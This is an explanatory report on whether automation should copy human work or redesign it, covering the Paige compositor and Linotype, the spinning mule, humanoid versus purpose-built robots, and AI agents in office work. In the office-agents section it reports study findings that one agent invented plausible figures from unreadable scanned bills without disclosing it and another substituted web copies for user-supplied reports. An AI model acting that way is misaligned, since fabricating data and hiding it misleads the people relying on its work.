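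James Paige, an inventor from Rochester, New York, set out to mechanize the hand compositor's work. His machine took ready-made types from a store, assembled and justified them, and later returned them to their places. It was 9 feet long, weighed 3 tons and had 18,000 parts, according to WhatTheyThink's *Mark Twain's Folly* (2008). University of Houston's *The Paige Compositor* reports that he consciously copied the motions of the human hand. The keyboard was an exception because it let the operator enter a whole word in one stroke, which no compositor could do by hand. The machine followed the compositor most closely in its materials and sequence of steps.

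Ottmar Mergenthaler's Linotype, which began commercial work at the *New York Tribune* in 1886, cast lines of text instead of arranging ready-made type. When the operator pressed a key, a small brass mould for that letter slid into line. Wedges then rose between the words to spread the line to its full width, and the machine pumped molten metal against the moulds to cast the line as one solid bar. An arm lifted the moulds to the top of the machine, where each travelled along a rail until its pattern of teeth no longer held it up and it dropped into the right channel. After printing, the printer melted the bars down.

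The Linotype therefore still picked out letters one by one, spaced them and put them away. But it put away its own clean moulds within seconds, instead of sorting thousands of inky types after printing. One drawback of the redesign was that the operator had to recast the whole line to correct one wrong letter.

An average compositor set about 700 ems an hour (an em is roughly the width of a letter m), according to Invention & Technology. The University of Houston account says the Linotype was five times as fast as hand work and the Paige 60 percent faster than the Linotype, which would mean roughly 3,500 and 5,600 ems an hour. Although the Paige, the copy, was faster, only two ever existed, according to CircuitousRoot, a website on the history of printing machinery. By 1911, 25,000 Linotypes were in daily use, and the labour they saved often cut costs by half, according to the Skyscraper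 Museum.

Paige's main backer was the writer Mark Twain, who had worked as a printer in his youth. Twain guessed that the world would need about 100,000 of the machines. That was optimistic but not absurd, given how many Linotypes printers eventually bought. He lost more than $180,000 according to American Heritage, and nearly $250,000 according to Alexander Lawson Archive's *January 5*. In 1898 the Mergenthaler company bought both machines and all the rights and patents for $20,000.

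### What sank the Paige

*The "mechanical miracle" that ruined Mark Twain's life*, a historian's essay on Res Obscura, argues that new technologies usually succeed by redesigning a task, and that Paige's machine failed because it automated what people were already doing. The University of Houston account gives the same explanation and adds that the Linotype was simpler, cheaper and easier to maintain because Mergenthaler ignored how hands move.

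Other typesetting machines suggest that the harm in copying the compositor came from reusing old type rather than from producing separate letters. In October 1891 American newspaper publishers tested three machines in Chicago, though not the Paige. The fastest was the McMillan, which set ready-made type at 4,040 ems an hour. But it needed three skilled workers, as Alexander Lawson Archive's *October 12* reports, or one for every 1,350 ems, and the publishers did not prefer it. The Monotype, the other machine that lasted alongside the Linotype, produced separate letters like those a compositor would have used, but cast them fresh each time. Printers were evidently happy to buy a machine that still produced individual types.

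An incident from January 1889 shows why. Twain was watching the Paige justify its first line when it inserted a space that seemed to be the wrong thickness, and everyone assumed it had failed. Paige then realized that one of the types had a speck of dirt on it, and that the machine had measured the dirt and used a thinner space to compensate. Twain thought this showed that the machine knew more than any man who ever lived. The incident shows how much mechanism Paige needed to cope with used type, which could carry old dirt that freshly cast type doesn't have.

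A more complex machine also tends to break down more often and be harder to understand. Suppose, for illustration, that each part has one chance in 100,000 of failing each day, independently of the others. A machine with 18,000 parts would then break down about one day in six, and a machine with 3,000 parts about one day in 34. Paige's patent attorney said that he "became lost in the wilderness of appalling details". The Patent Office nicknamed Paige's application "The Whale", and its examiners took 30 days to read it.

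Delay and lack of money look more like results of this complexity than separate causes. Paige had a working machine in 1882 but kept improving it, and it did not justify a line until 1889. By the time of its main trial in 1894, the big New York newspapers had installed rows of Linotypes. Paige's character deserves some of the blame, because a more disciplined inventor might have sold a simpler version in the 1880s, though that version would still have had to sort used type.

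Res Obscura adds that the Linotype's early success paid for improvements that eventually made it far superior. That may be true of its reliability and range, but Bureau of Labor Statistics (1929) figures from one American newspaper show little gain in speed. Operators there took 66.1 hours to set the machine-set text for four pages in 1896 and 64.3 hours in 1926. If the Paige really was 60 percent faster, the Linotype beat it without ever matching its speed. The newspaper still employed hand compositors in 1926, and they earned about two-fifths of its total wages for setting type.

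### The self-acting mule and the ring frame

Spinning thins out a loose rope of cotton fibres and twists it so that the fibres hold together. On a simple spinning wheel, the spinner drew the fibres away from a turning spindle with one hand, stopped, and wound the finished length onto the spindle. Samuel Crompton's mule, from the 1770s, alternated in the same way. A carriage full of spindles rolled back about five feet, drawing and twisting the yarn, and rolled forward to wind it on. At first a spinner had to push the carriage and control the winding, but the self-acting version that Richard Roberts patented in 1825 did both itself.

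The largest mules had 1,320 spindles, which moved away from the cotton and back four times a minute and spun five miles of yarn in that time. The mule was not a complete copy of hand spinning, because it also had rollers to thin the cotton, which no hand spinner used. Its rival, the ring frame, twisted and wound the yarn at the same time without stopping. The ring frame also had a distant ancestor in hand spinning, the Saxony wheel, a treadle-driven wheel that twisted and wound the yarn at once while the spinner's fingers drew out the fibres. The mule was still the closer copy, because its spindles moved much as a spinner's hand had done.

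*New Answers to Old Questions* (Leunig, 2000) compares the two machines as Lancashire's mill owners knew them between 1880 and 1913. A yarn's count measures its fineness as the number of 840-yard lengths in a pound, so a pound of count 40 yarn is about 19 miles long.

| | Self-acting mule | Ring frame |
|---|---|---|
| Output per spindle-hour (mule = 1) | 1 | 1.45 |
| Raw cotton | Could use cheaper grades | Needed better grades |
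| Fineness of yarn | All counts | Rarely above 40 in Britain |
| Strength of yarn | Weaker | Stronger |
| Workers | Relatively well-paid men | Lower-paid women |
| Form of the finished yarn | A package of yarn alone | Yarn on a heavy wooden bobbin |

The bobbin mattered because many Lancashire firms only spun or only wove, so yarn had to move between mills. A bobbin weighed twice as much as the yarn it held and had to be returned empty. For each pound of yarn, a carrier moved three pounds out and two pounds back, five times the load for mule yarn. Mule yarn for the weft, the thread that crosses the cloth, could also go straight into the shuttle of an ordinary power loom, while ring yarn had to be rewound first.

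### Why Lancashire kept its mules

In 1907, by Leunig's figures, mules still made up 78 percent of Lancashire's spinning capacity, counting each ring spindle as 1.45 mule spindles. Early historians blamed conservative owners for keeping old machines. The economic historian Lars Sandberg challenged this in 1969 by showing that mules were often the cheaper choice. William Lazonick, also an economic historian, agreed that owners had judged their costs correctly, but argued that those costs arose because separate firms did the spinning and the weaving.

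Leunig tested this argument with a government survey of wages from 1906, which showed how much spinning and weaving each district did. If transport costs kept spinners from buying rings, those with weavers nearby should have bought more of them, even when the spinners and weavers were separate firms. In Blackburn, each of the eight specialized spinning mills he could locate had more than twenty weaving mills within half a mile. In Oldham, spinners produced about 23 times as much yarn as local weavers could use.

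For coarse yarn, where both machines were practical, rings made up 75 percent of the new spindles that combined spinning and weaving firms bought between 1880 and 1906. They made up 71 percent in districts with plenty of weavers and only 18 percent in Oldham. The 71 percent figure includes some combined firms. If these accounted for about half the total, rings made up about two-thirds of the new spindles bought by separate spinners with weavers nearby. Distance from weavers therefore seems to have discouraged rings far more than separate ownership did.

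Yet transport explains only a small part of the mule's survival. Leunig estimates that without transport costs, Lancashire would have had 8 percent fewer mule spindles. More than half of Lancashire's capacity spun yarn that was finer than count 40 or went to buyers outside the Lancashire weaving trade, and the mule was better for both. In the United States, where rings dominated, only 8 percent of yarn was finer than count 40, compared with 44 percent in Lancashire. Another fifth of Lancashire's capacity spun coarse weft, which suited the power looms its weavers already owned.

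Leunig's model predicts the equivalent of 12.3 million mule spindles in rings for 1907, close to the actual 12.0 million. But he had to assume some of the inputs, such as the share of coarse yarn that combined firms made, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The economists Gary Saxonhouse and Gavin Wright also objected that mills in India and Russia bought both machines without keeping the mules for finer yarn. They thought the mule's main attraction was its ability to use poor cotton. In a separate paper on the raw cotton market, Leunig found from prices that Lancashire mills could have saved little by switching between grades. That weakens their explanation for Britain, though not necessarily for India or Russia.

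Good reasons for keeping mules in 1907 may not have lasted. Lazonick points out in *The Decline of the British Cotton Industry* that British mills still relied on mules into the 1960s, after almost all other cotton industries had given them up. He blames the industry's inherited structure of small, separate firms. Mills elsewhere still use modern mules to spin cashmere and fine merino wool.

### Which movements were worth copying

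The copies that failed reproduced movements that added nothing to the product. Passing the whole needle through the cloth does not make a better seam, and sorting the type after printing does not improve the newspaper. Hand workers did these things because their needles and type required it. The mule's drawing movement, however, did improve the product. It treated the cotton more gently than the ring did and made better fine yarn, which Lancashire's customers would pay for.

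Thimonnier's machine fits this explanation too, since the embroiderer's hook made its stitch without any movement that was hard to mechanize. But three trades are too few to establish a rule, and it is easier to see which movements mattered once one design has won. The outcome also depended on the market. In New England, where mills spun mostly coarse yarn and wove it on the same site, the mule's advantages mattered much less, and the ring replaced it decades earlier.

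## Humanoid robots and purpose-built robots

A sewing machine or a spinning mule made one product, so its inventor could work out which of the hand worker's movements mattered. Builders of humanoid robots want one machine to do many jobs, including some they have not yet studied, so they copy the whole body. A humanoid robot has two arms, two hands and usually two legs, and its makers intend it to use the stairs, tools and workstations people already use. A purpose-built robot has only the parts its task needs, and its owner often rearranges the workplace around it.

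### The case for a human body

The chief executive of Figure, an American humanoid company, describes a choice between "millions of different types of robots serving unique tasks" and one humanoid serving them all. Brooks quotes this view in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* to argue against it. Tesla's chief executive has predicted that his company's humanoid, Optimus, could bring in $30 trillion in revenue. As early as 1948, in a paper Brooks also quotes, Turing wrote that the sure way to build an intelligent machine was to replace every part of a man with machinery, but he thought this too hard for the technology of the day.

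One argument for the human shape is that people built their surroundings to fit themselves, so a robot that can climb stairs, open doors and reach an ordinary shelf spares its owner the expense of rebuilding. Sankaet Pathak, who runs the humanoid company Foundation, says in Sacra's *Humanoids Reduce Wasted Motion in Factories* that wheeled robots take longer to turn, which slows factory work in cramped spaces. Sacra's investment researchers conclude that wheels tend to work better on fixed transport routes, while legs look better where a job mixes carrying, turning and reaching among people.

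A single design could also serve many buyers, which would spread its development cost and allow mass production. A human shape may make training cheaper too. Figure says its robots see and move much as people do, so they can learn from everyday video of people working. Tesla has recorded workers folding T-shirts or picking things up while wearing helmets and backpacks with five cameras.

### Legs, hands and touch

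Many places built for people also suit wheels, because people push trolleys, wheelchairs and pallet jacks through them. In *Robots That Look Like Us*, Dégallier Rochat (2025) writes that wheels suit factories because the floors are normally flat and robots seldom need to climb stairs. She adds that legged robots are slower and less stable, and cites an estimate that the humanoid Optimus costs five to ten times as much as a conventional collaborative robot, an arm that can work safely beside people. Even Google, which makes software for humanoids, says in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that no single robot fits every task. It recommends wheels indoors and suggests that a humanoid may do better on uneven ground.

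Balance is also a safety problem. If a wheeled robot loses power, it usually stops where it is, but a two-legged robot falls over. An emergency stop, the usual protection around industrial machines, can therefore endanger anyone nearby. The danger grows quickly with size. A humanoid twice as tall as another of the same build weighs eight times as much, and its weight falls twice as far, so the fall releases 16 times the energy. Brooks lists the safety of people near walking humanoids among the problems engineers still have to solve. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robots Are Falling Short on Efficiency* points out that walking also drains the battery, which limits how long a humanoid can work between charges. A robot arm bolted to the floor avoids this limit because it can run on mains power.

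Brooks, a roboticist whose company makes wheeled warehouse robots, thinks hands are the main obstacle. Engineers have worked on robot hands for more than sixty years, yet most industrial robots still use suction cups or two parallel fingers that open and close. One German supplier sells over a thousand kinds of two-fingered gripper. Hands with jointed fingers have not been strong or durable enough for industrial work.

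He also doubts that video can teach a robot to use such hands, because a video of someone turning a key does not record how hard the person pushed or what the fingers felt. The usual reply is that computers learned to recognize speech and images from large amounts of data. Brooks answers that engineers had first prepared those data in ways that suited human hearing and sight, and that robotics has no comparable method for touch. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over people's manual jobs within decades.

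Later results have weakened part of this argument. Brooks supported it with fifteen everyday tasks that his colleague Benjie Holson had proposed as a test for humanoids, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. In a June 2026 interview in Scientific American, *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but the company Physical Intelligence got its robots to do both with vision alone by giving them more demonstrations.

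That result weakens the claim that robots need touch, but it offers little support for giving them a human shape. The robots used simple grippers instead of human-like hands. They also learned from people who steered the robots themselves through each task hundreds of times, a method that works for a robot of any shape.

### Warehouses rebuilt for robots

In an ordinary warehouse, a picker walks along the aisles with a list and takes items off the shelves. A humanoid could copy this job directly. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a company that had instead changed the job so that the shelves came to the picker. The method works like this:

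1. Workers store goods on free-standing shelf units, packed closely together in an area that people normally stay out of.
2. When an order arrives, software chooses a unit that holds the item and sends a flat, wheeled robot to it.
3. The robot drives underneath, lifts the whole unit and follows markers on the floor to a station at the edge.
4. A person at the station takes the item from the shelf and puts it in a box.
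5. The robot returns the unit to any free space, often closer to the stations if its goods are in demand.

The robot does not need legs, arms or hands, and it does not have to recognize products. The person still picks up objects of every shape, which is the hardest part for machines. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, a total that includes several other types.

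Bringing shelves to a picker saves the time spent walking between them. Suppose a picker needs 10 seconds to handle each item and walks for 30 seconds between items, which makes 90 items an hour. A humanoid that walked the aisles at a person's speed would leave the rate at 90. If robots bring shelves often enough that the picker waits only 2 seconds for each, the rate rises to 300. But if a robot's round trip lasts two minutes and the picker takes one item from each shelf, the station needs ten robots to keep up.

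Other redesigns have changed the goods. Brooks describes how soft shipping packages and suction grippers developed together, because a suction cup can lift a soft package faster than any other kind of gripper. Robots with these grippers are fast. In *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop*, Edwards (2026) puts the best humanoid demonstrations of parcel sorting at about 1,000 picks an hour in controlled conditions, and specialized robots at between 1,300 and nearly 3,000. Edwards gives no source for these figures and co-founded a company that automates parcel handling, but they are the most direct comparison of the two kinds of robot at the same task. *Humanoid Robots in Warehouses*, from warehouseautomation.ca, similarly objects that humanoids working at half the speed of a human picker are really competing with conveyors, sorters and shuttles, which are already faster than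 people.

### Tests in car factories and simulated homes

The most prominent factory trial of a humanoid in 2026 used software from Google DeepMind. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces a new version of the company's robot-control model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. The Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) describes the trial, which took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. An Apollo 2 humanoid from the American company Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in the matching containers. One AI model tracked the whole job while another controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time.

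Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the pace of the line. The number of attempts matters because 24 successes in 25 tries would leave a plausible range of 80 to 99 percent for the robot's true success rate, while 960 in 1,000 would narrow it to about 95 to 97 percent. It is also unclear whether an attempt meant one bracket or a full container. If it meant one bracket, and each container held ten, about a third of containers would have at least one failure (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34), and someone would have to find and correct those failures.

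The model's laboratory results varied more by task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, gives success rates of 93 percent for closing a toolbox (up from 0 with the previous model), 75 percent for taking down a hanging mug (up from 29) and 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan (up from 0).

Google DeepMind has also tried one model on different bodies. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the version before Gemini Robotics 2 picked things up with the Apollo humanoid 68 percent of the time from a table, 76 percent from a shelf and 46 percent from the floor. On a fixed station with two arms and simple grippers, it succeeded at 74 percent of general pick-and-place tasks. The objects and tasks may have differed, so the small gap at table height proves little. But even at 46 percent, the humanoid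 has an advantage in picking things up from the floor across the room, because a fixed station cannot reach them.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests general-purpose language models as robot controllers. Each model operated a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice runs and kept only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

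OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 30 of its attempts to play a tune on a toy piano, add a number on an abacus or fit a part onto a cart that a conveyor had delivered. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without knocking a package out of place. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none of their attempts at loading a washing machine ended with any laundry in the machine. These failures fit the argument that hands are the hard part, although cloth is also difficult to simulate.

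Such results go out of date quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot benchmarks into one index. On the five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, the best system could do 43 percent of the tasks with a success rate of at least 80 percent in November 2026, up from 25 percent of the tasks three months earlier. That share had risen by only 8 percentage points in the year before that. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in the index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robot control. This counts against the idea that specialized machines usually win, at least for the software that controls a robot. Playground also notes that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

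Neither the Mercedes trial nor the simulation measured the cost per part handled or included a dedicated machine for comparison. For example, a factory could have its supplier deliver the brackets in trays that hold each one in a known position, so that an ordinary robot arm could pick them without recognizing them. The simulation also left out wear, flat batteries and falls onto real people.

### What an hour of robot work costs

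Humanoids are still expensive. Edwards reports that one leading developer put the cost at several hundred thousand dollars per robot. Sacra's *Humanoids need under $60K and human speed* prices Digit, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, at about $150,000, including integration. It argues that humanoids often don't make economic sense unless they cost less than $60,000 and work at nearly human speed.

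Arithmetic supports a threshold of roughly that size. Assume a robot lasts five years and works either one shift (2,000 hours a year) or three (6,000 hours). Dividing its price by its total working hours, and then by its speed relative to a person, gives its cost per hour of human work replaced.

| Price of robot | Speed (person = 1) | Cost with one shift | Cost with three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
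| $300,000 | 1/2 | $60 | $20 |
| $150,000 | 1/3 | $45 | $15 |
| $60,000 | 1 | $6 | $2 |

The owner also pays for repairs, electricity and supervision. The cost of supervision depends on how many robots one person can look after. If a supervisor earns $30 an hour and looks after 50 robots, as Edwards thinks possible, supervision costs 60 cents an hour per robot. If each robot needs its own remote operator at the same wage, it costs the full $30, and the owner saves no labour.

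The AI model can be a large cost too. Playground projects that if progress since September continues, within a year the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark for real robots, in minutes and for about $12 each. A person paid $20 an hour earns $12 in 36 minutes, so they would still be cheaper for any task they could finish in less time.

Some factories have found work for humanoids at current prices. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* reports that Agility's robots carry bins at a plant of the German parts maker Schaeffler for roughly what human labour would cost, but that few humanoids work in industry. BMW has said it will deploy Figure's latest humanoid after a pilot with an earlier model in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) argues that humanoids will spread and that the open question is how quickly. Executives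 at the Automate trade show that June were more cautious, naming cost and the difficulty of scaling up among the remaining obstacles (Manufacturing Dive, 2026).

Despite his doubts, Edwards expects mass production to make humanoids much cheaper and thinks Tesla's experience with cars will put it ahead. Chinese makers already sell cheaper, less capable humanoids, but American regulators have moved to ban their import on security grounds.

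### Which sites suit which robot

Under the break-even rule, redesign saves money only at high volume, but for robots the number of different jobs also matters. In a hypothetical example, two sites each handle 10 million items a year. One does a single job, and the other splits its items evenly among ten jobs. A humanoid costs $150,000, handles 3 million items a year and needs $10,000 of set-up for each new job. A dedicated machine costs $300,000 to install and handles 12 million items a year, but can do only one job.

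| Site | Humanoids | Dedicated machines |
|---|---|---|
| One job of 10 million items | 4 robots, $610,000 | 1 machine, $300,000 |
| Ten jobs of 1 million items | 4 robots, $700,000 | 10 machines, $3,000,000 |

With these numbers, dedicated machines are cheaper for one or two jobs, and humanoids are cheaper for three or more. If all ten jobs had to run at once, the second site would need ten humanoids, which would cost $1.6 million in total, still about half the price of ten dedicated machines. This agrees with Dégallier Rochat, who writes that full automation suits long runs of standard goods but is a poor fit for small or customized batches.

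The calculation supports a robot that can do many jobs, but that robot need not look like a person. A wheeled base with two arms and simple grippers might do all ten jobs for less, if none involved stairs. Better software strengthens the case for such designs. Google DeepMind's model can adapt to a new robot body in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. *Robot-Use Agents*, an MIT essay, suggests that AI agents may soon operate any robot connected to the internet, although command delays and doubts about reliability still limit them. If one model can run many kinds of body, a company can spread the model's cost across all its robots and choose a cheap body for each site. Legs and human-like hands are then worth buying only for work that needs them, such as on rough ground or in homes with stairs.

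Buyers must also want the flexibility, since a factory that uses a flexible robot for only one task pays for an ability it never uses. In the 2010s Rethink Robotics, which Brooks founded, sold Baxter, a two-armed robot with a face on a screen. Production workers could easily teach it new tasks. The company sold thousands of Baxters and of a later model, but struggled to break into the market. Dégallier Rochat retells a former investor's explanation that factories had wanted a cheap robot to do the same task over and over.

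Small sites with varied work have the most use for that ability, but they often run a single shift, which makes an expensive robot hard to justify. Edwards points out that a humanoid at current prices needs to work around the clock to pay for itself, and that a business busy enough for that could usually earn the same money back sooner by buying specialized equipment. Small farms faced a similar problem with tractors, and many hired a neighbour's. A small workshop could likewise hire a humanoid for a few days at a time, if moving it and teaching it the work cost less than the labour it saved.

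## AI agents in office work

Makers of AI agents for office work have to decide how much of a human worker to copy. They can design an agent to use the same software as a person, follow the same steps or, most ambitiously, take over the whole job as a drop-in replacement.

### The drop-in worker

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early statement of the idea in *Situational Awareness*. He expected something like "a drop-in remote worker" by 2027, but thought the chatbots of 2024 fell short in three ways. First, they lacked information about the company. He compared GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to a clever recruit five minutes after arriving, who has not yet read any documents or met the team. Second, they could not work for long. Models process text in tokens, each a word or part of one. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, the few hundred tokens that a model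 could then use coherently equalled a few minutes of thought, while millions would equal several months. Third, they could not use a computer as a person does to join video calls, send emails and open ordinary programs.

He argued that companies have to rearrange their work and build new systems to get much out of a weaker model. A drop-in worker would need little of this, because it could read the existing documents, answer messages from colleagues and use the same programs as everyone else. He thought that companies might still be adapting to the weaker models when drop-in workers arrived, and that the economic value of AI would then jump. He acknowledged that progress could stall, and that regulation or social choices might slow adoption in medicine and law.

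In terms of the break-even rule, such a system would have almost no set-up cost at each workplace, and one design could serve millions of jobs. Makers of humanoids hope for the same savings, but software is far cheaper to copy than a robot. If the agent did one part of the job badly, a manager could also easily give that part to a person, since the work would still be in a form that people understood.

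The usual reply to the idea of a drop-in AI worker is that firms gain most from a new technology when they reorganize around it. *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, Serôdio's essay on the role of firms, points out that electrification took forty years to raise productivity because owners had to redesign their factories. Suppose an office report takes ten working days, of which an analyst spends two writing and eight waiting for data, comments and approvals. An agent that writes ten times as fast would cut the writing to 0.2 days, but the report would still take 8.2. To get it in three days, the company would have to change who supplies the data and who approves the result.

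Aschenbrenner could still be right about drop-in workers. A company that saves most of an analyst's salary may accept getting the report almost as late as before, and it could install agents first and reorganize later. The drop-in worker looks most promising where most of the cost comes from doing the steps rather than from passing work between people.

### Familiar steps, different tools

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded people and agents doing the same 16 tasks. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each task, who could use any software they liked. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and included checking attendance records, predicting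 share prices and designing a logo.

The recordings of people captured every click, keystroke and screen. Software split each recording wherever the screen changed sharply, and a language model merged the pieces into steps with a recognizable purpose, such as formatting a spreadsheet. The researchers then compared the agents' steps with the people's and found that about 83 percent matched, nearly always in the same order.

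People opened Excel, PowerPoint or a design program, while the agents wrote code for almost everything, including slides and logos. To design a company's web page, one agent drew a picture with a Python library and another wrote the page in HTML. All the agents could click and type, but they seldom did. They matched 34.9 percent of the finer steps taken by people who also programmed, but only 7.1 percent of those taken by people who did not. The agents thus copied the sequence of steps but redesigned how they carried out each one.

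Aschenbrenner had expected models to use a computer "like a human would". These agents did not, though they could still fit into an office where only the finished file matters. Agents work most easily with formats such as HTML and Markdown, a simple way of marking up text, but their users want Word documents and PowerPoint slides. Converting the agents' work into those formats was a frequent cause of failure.

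On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.3 percent less time than people. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 a task, while the two versions of OpenHands cost $0.94 and $2.39, savings of 96 and 90 percent. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than people's, so a finished task costs more than a single attempt. If, for example, a company gave every task to the more expensive agent, spent $5 checking each result and paid a person $24.79 to redo half of them, the average task would cost about $19.80, a saving of 20 percent instead of 90.

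Some failures were also hard to notice. One agent could not read the figures on scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another struggled to extract numbers from a company's reports the user had supplied, and searched the web for other copies instead. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage such behaviour when it rewards agents for producing an output but does not check how they did so.

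When the researchers gave the agent a description of how people had done the task with the bills, it opened the bills one at a time, copied out the figures and combined them correctly. The same kind of help did not work on a data analysis task where the agent could not find its way through the folders. When a person collected the files and the agent did the rest, the work was done 68.7 percent faster than when the person worked alone.

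About a quarter of the freelancers' workflows used AI tools. People who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3 percent faster than those who didn't use it, and their workflows changed little. Those who gave AI the whole task were 17.7 percent slower, because they spent so long checking and correcting its work. This slowdown may be weak evidence against handing over a whole job, because three-quarters of the AI users were in the faster group. If these shares refer to the 48 recorded workflows, the slower group contained only about three people, who may also have been less expert to begin with.

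### Results from newer models

GPT-4o came out in 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, so the success rates in this experiment are out of date. The Remote Labor Index is a better guide to current ability. It consists of 240 freelance projects, worth $600 each on average, in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare an agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count it as a success only if it is at least as good.

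When the index first appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Eight months later, in results from July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 succeeded on 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the testers also gave these models better supporting software, so the models do not account for the whole gain. These figures predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

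A freelance project is also easier to hand over than a permanent job because a client can describe it in one message and it has a definite end. An agent that completed every project in the index might still be unable to learn a company's habits or work with colleagues for months.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) gave models a standardized exam in using Microsoft Office. Models that had to write a complete program in one attempt scored only 36.6 percent, mostly because their programs crashed. Agents that could run their code and correct it scored 68.8 percent, though their corrections sometimes spoiled work that had been right. The exam did not compare these agents with ones that operate Office on screen, so it doesn't show whether writing code is the better method or only the one models have practiced more.

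*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) tested work that depends on many linked files. Twenty experts who could use agents as assistants did clearly better than agents working alone, and their results held up as the tasks became harder. This is evidence that a person still improved the results in May 2026. But the comparison does not show how much the agents contributed to the experts' results, or whether the improvement was worth the experts' pay.

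### Checking once instead of three times

If a person must check everything an agent does, checking soon becomes the main cost. A firm can avoid much of this checking with what Demirer and colleagues call an AI chain, a series of AI steps with one check at the end.

In a simplified case, a piece of work has three steps. AI completes each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. A person needs v minutes to instruct the AI and check a result. The AI's time is not counted, and the AI starts over after each failure until it succeeds.

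If the person checks every step separately, each step takes 1/p attempts on average, for a total of 3v/p minutes. If the person checks only the end, all three steps must be right in the same attempt, which has probability p³, so the work takes v/p³ minutes on average. Checking only the end takes less time when v/p³ < 3v/p, which simplifies to p² > 1/3, or p above about 0.577. With v at 4 minutes, the average times are as follows.

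| Chance that each step succeeds | Three separate checks (minutes) | One check at the end (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 24.0 | 32.0 |
| 0.577 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| 0.80 | 15.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.95 | 12.6 | 4.7 |

Better AI saves more time when a chain of steps is checked once than when each step is checked separately. Raising p from 0.577 to 0.95 saves about 16 minutes with a single check and about 8 with separate checks, so a firm that kept checking every step would miss about half of the gain.

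This result assumes that a person can check the product of three steps in 4 minutes, the same time it takes to check the product of one. With p at 0.95, the chain still takes less time overall as long as the final check takes less than 10.8 minutes. Someone who has to trace every figure in a report back to its source may well need longer.

The model also assumes that the person never misses a mistake. With p at 0.95, about 14 percent of attempts at the chain contain a mistake. A person who checks each step and misses one faulty result in five would let mistakes into about 3 percent of finished work. If the person checks only the final product, where early mistakes may be harder to see, and misses half of the faulty results, nearly 8 percent of accepted work is wrong. Invented figures from a scanned bill are hard to catch at that stage because they look normal in a finished spreadsheet.

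This matters even more in an example from Demirer and colleagues, where the three steps differ and a person working alone would be better off doing two of them by hand.

- The opening step takes 25 minutes by hand. AI gets it right 95 percent of the time, but checking it separately also takes 25 minutes.
- The middle step takes 6 minutes by hand, and AI succeeds at it only 30 percent of the time.
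- The last step takes 8 minutes by hand or 4 to check, and AI succeeds 90 percent of the time.

The original figures have no units, so this report uses minutes for convenience. Using AI only for the last step takes 35.4 minutes in total. Giving all three steps to AI and checking only the end result takes 15.6, mainly because nobody has to do or check the opening step. But the chain succeeds only about one time in four, so the person must recognize and reject about three bad results for every good one. The saving disappears if bad results are hard to recognize.

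The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, two steps suit AI fairly well and two suit it fairly badly. If the two kinds alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two that suit AI are adjacent, the firm can chain them, and the work takes about 24 minutes. The order is fixed in the model, but a firm that can change it has a reason to group such steps together. This would change the sequence of work rather than the machine, like moving the dressing of the warp out of the power loom.

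The model predicts sudden changes in how firms divide work between people and AI. In a two-step example where AI quality runs from 0 to 1, a firm uses no AI below 0.5 and uses it for one step between 0.5 and about 0.92. Above that, it chains both steps, and each further improvement saves more than the last. Aschenbrenner also expected a jump in value, but because companies would not have to change how they work. In this model, the jump comes when a firm changes which steps a person does or checks.

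### Looking for chains in real work

Testing the model requires data on which tasks people do with AI and the order of those tasks. Demirer and colleagues took the tasks from O*NET, a US government database that lists about 18,000 of them for more than 850 occupations. They used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to identify which ones AI was doing. O*NET does not give the order, so they asked GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to put each occupation's tasks in a sensible sequence. They also used a catalogue of business processes, such as procurement, in which practitioners had recorded the order.

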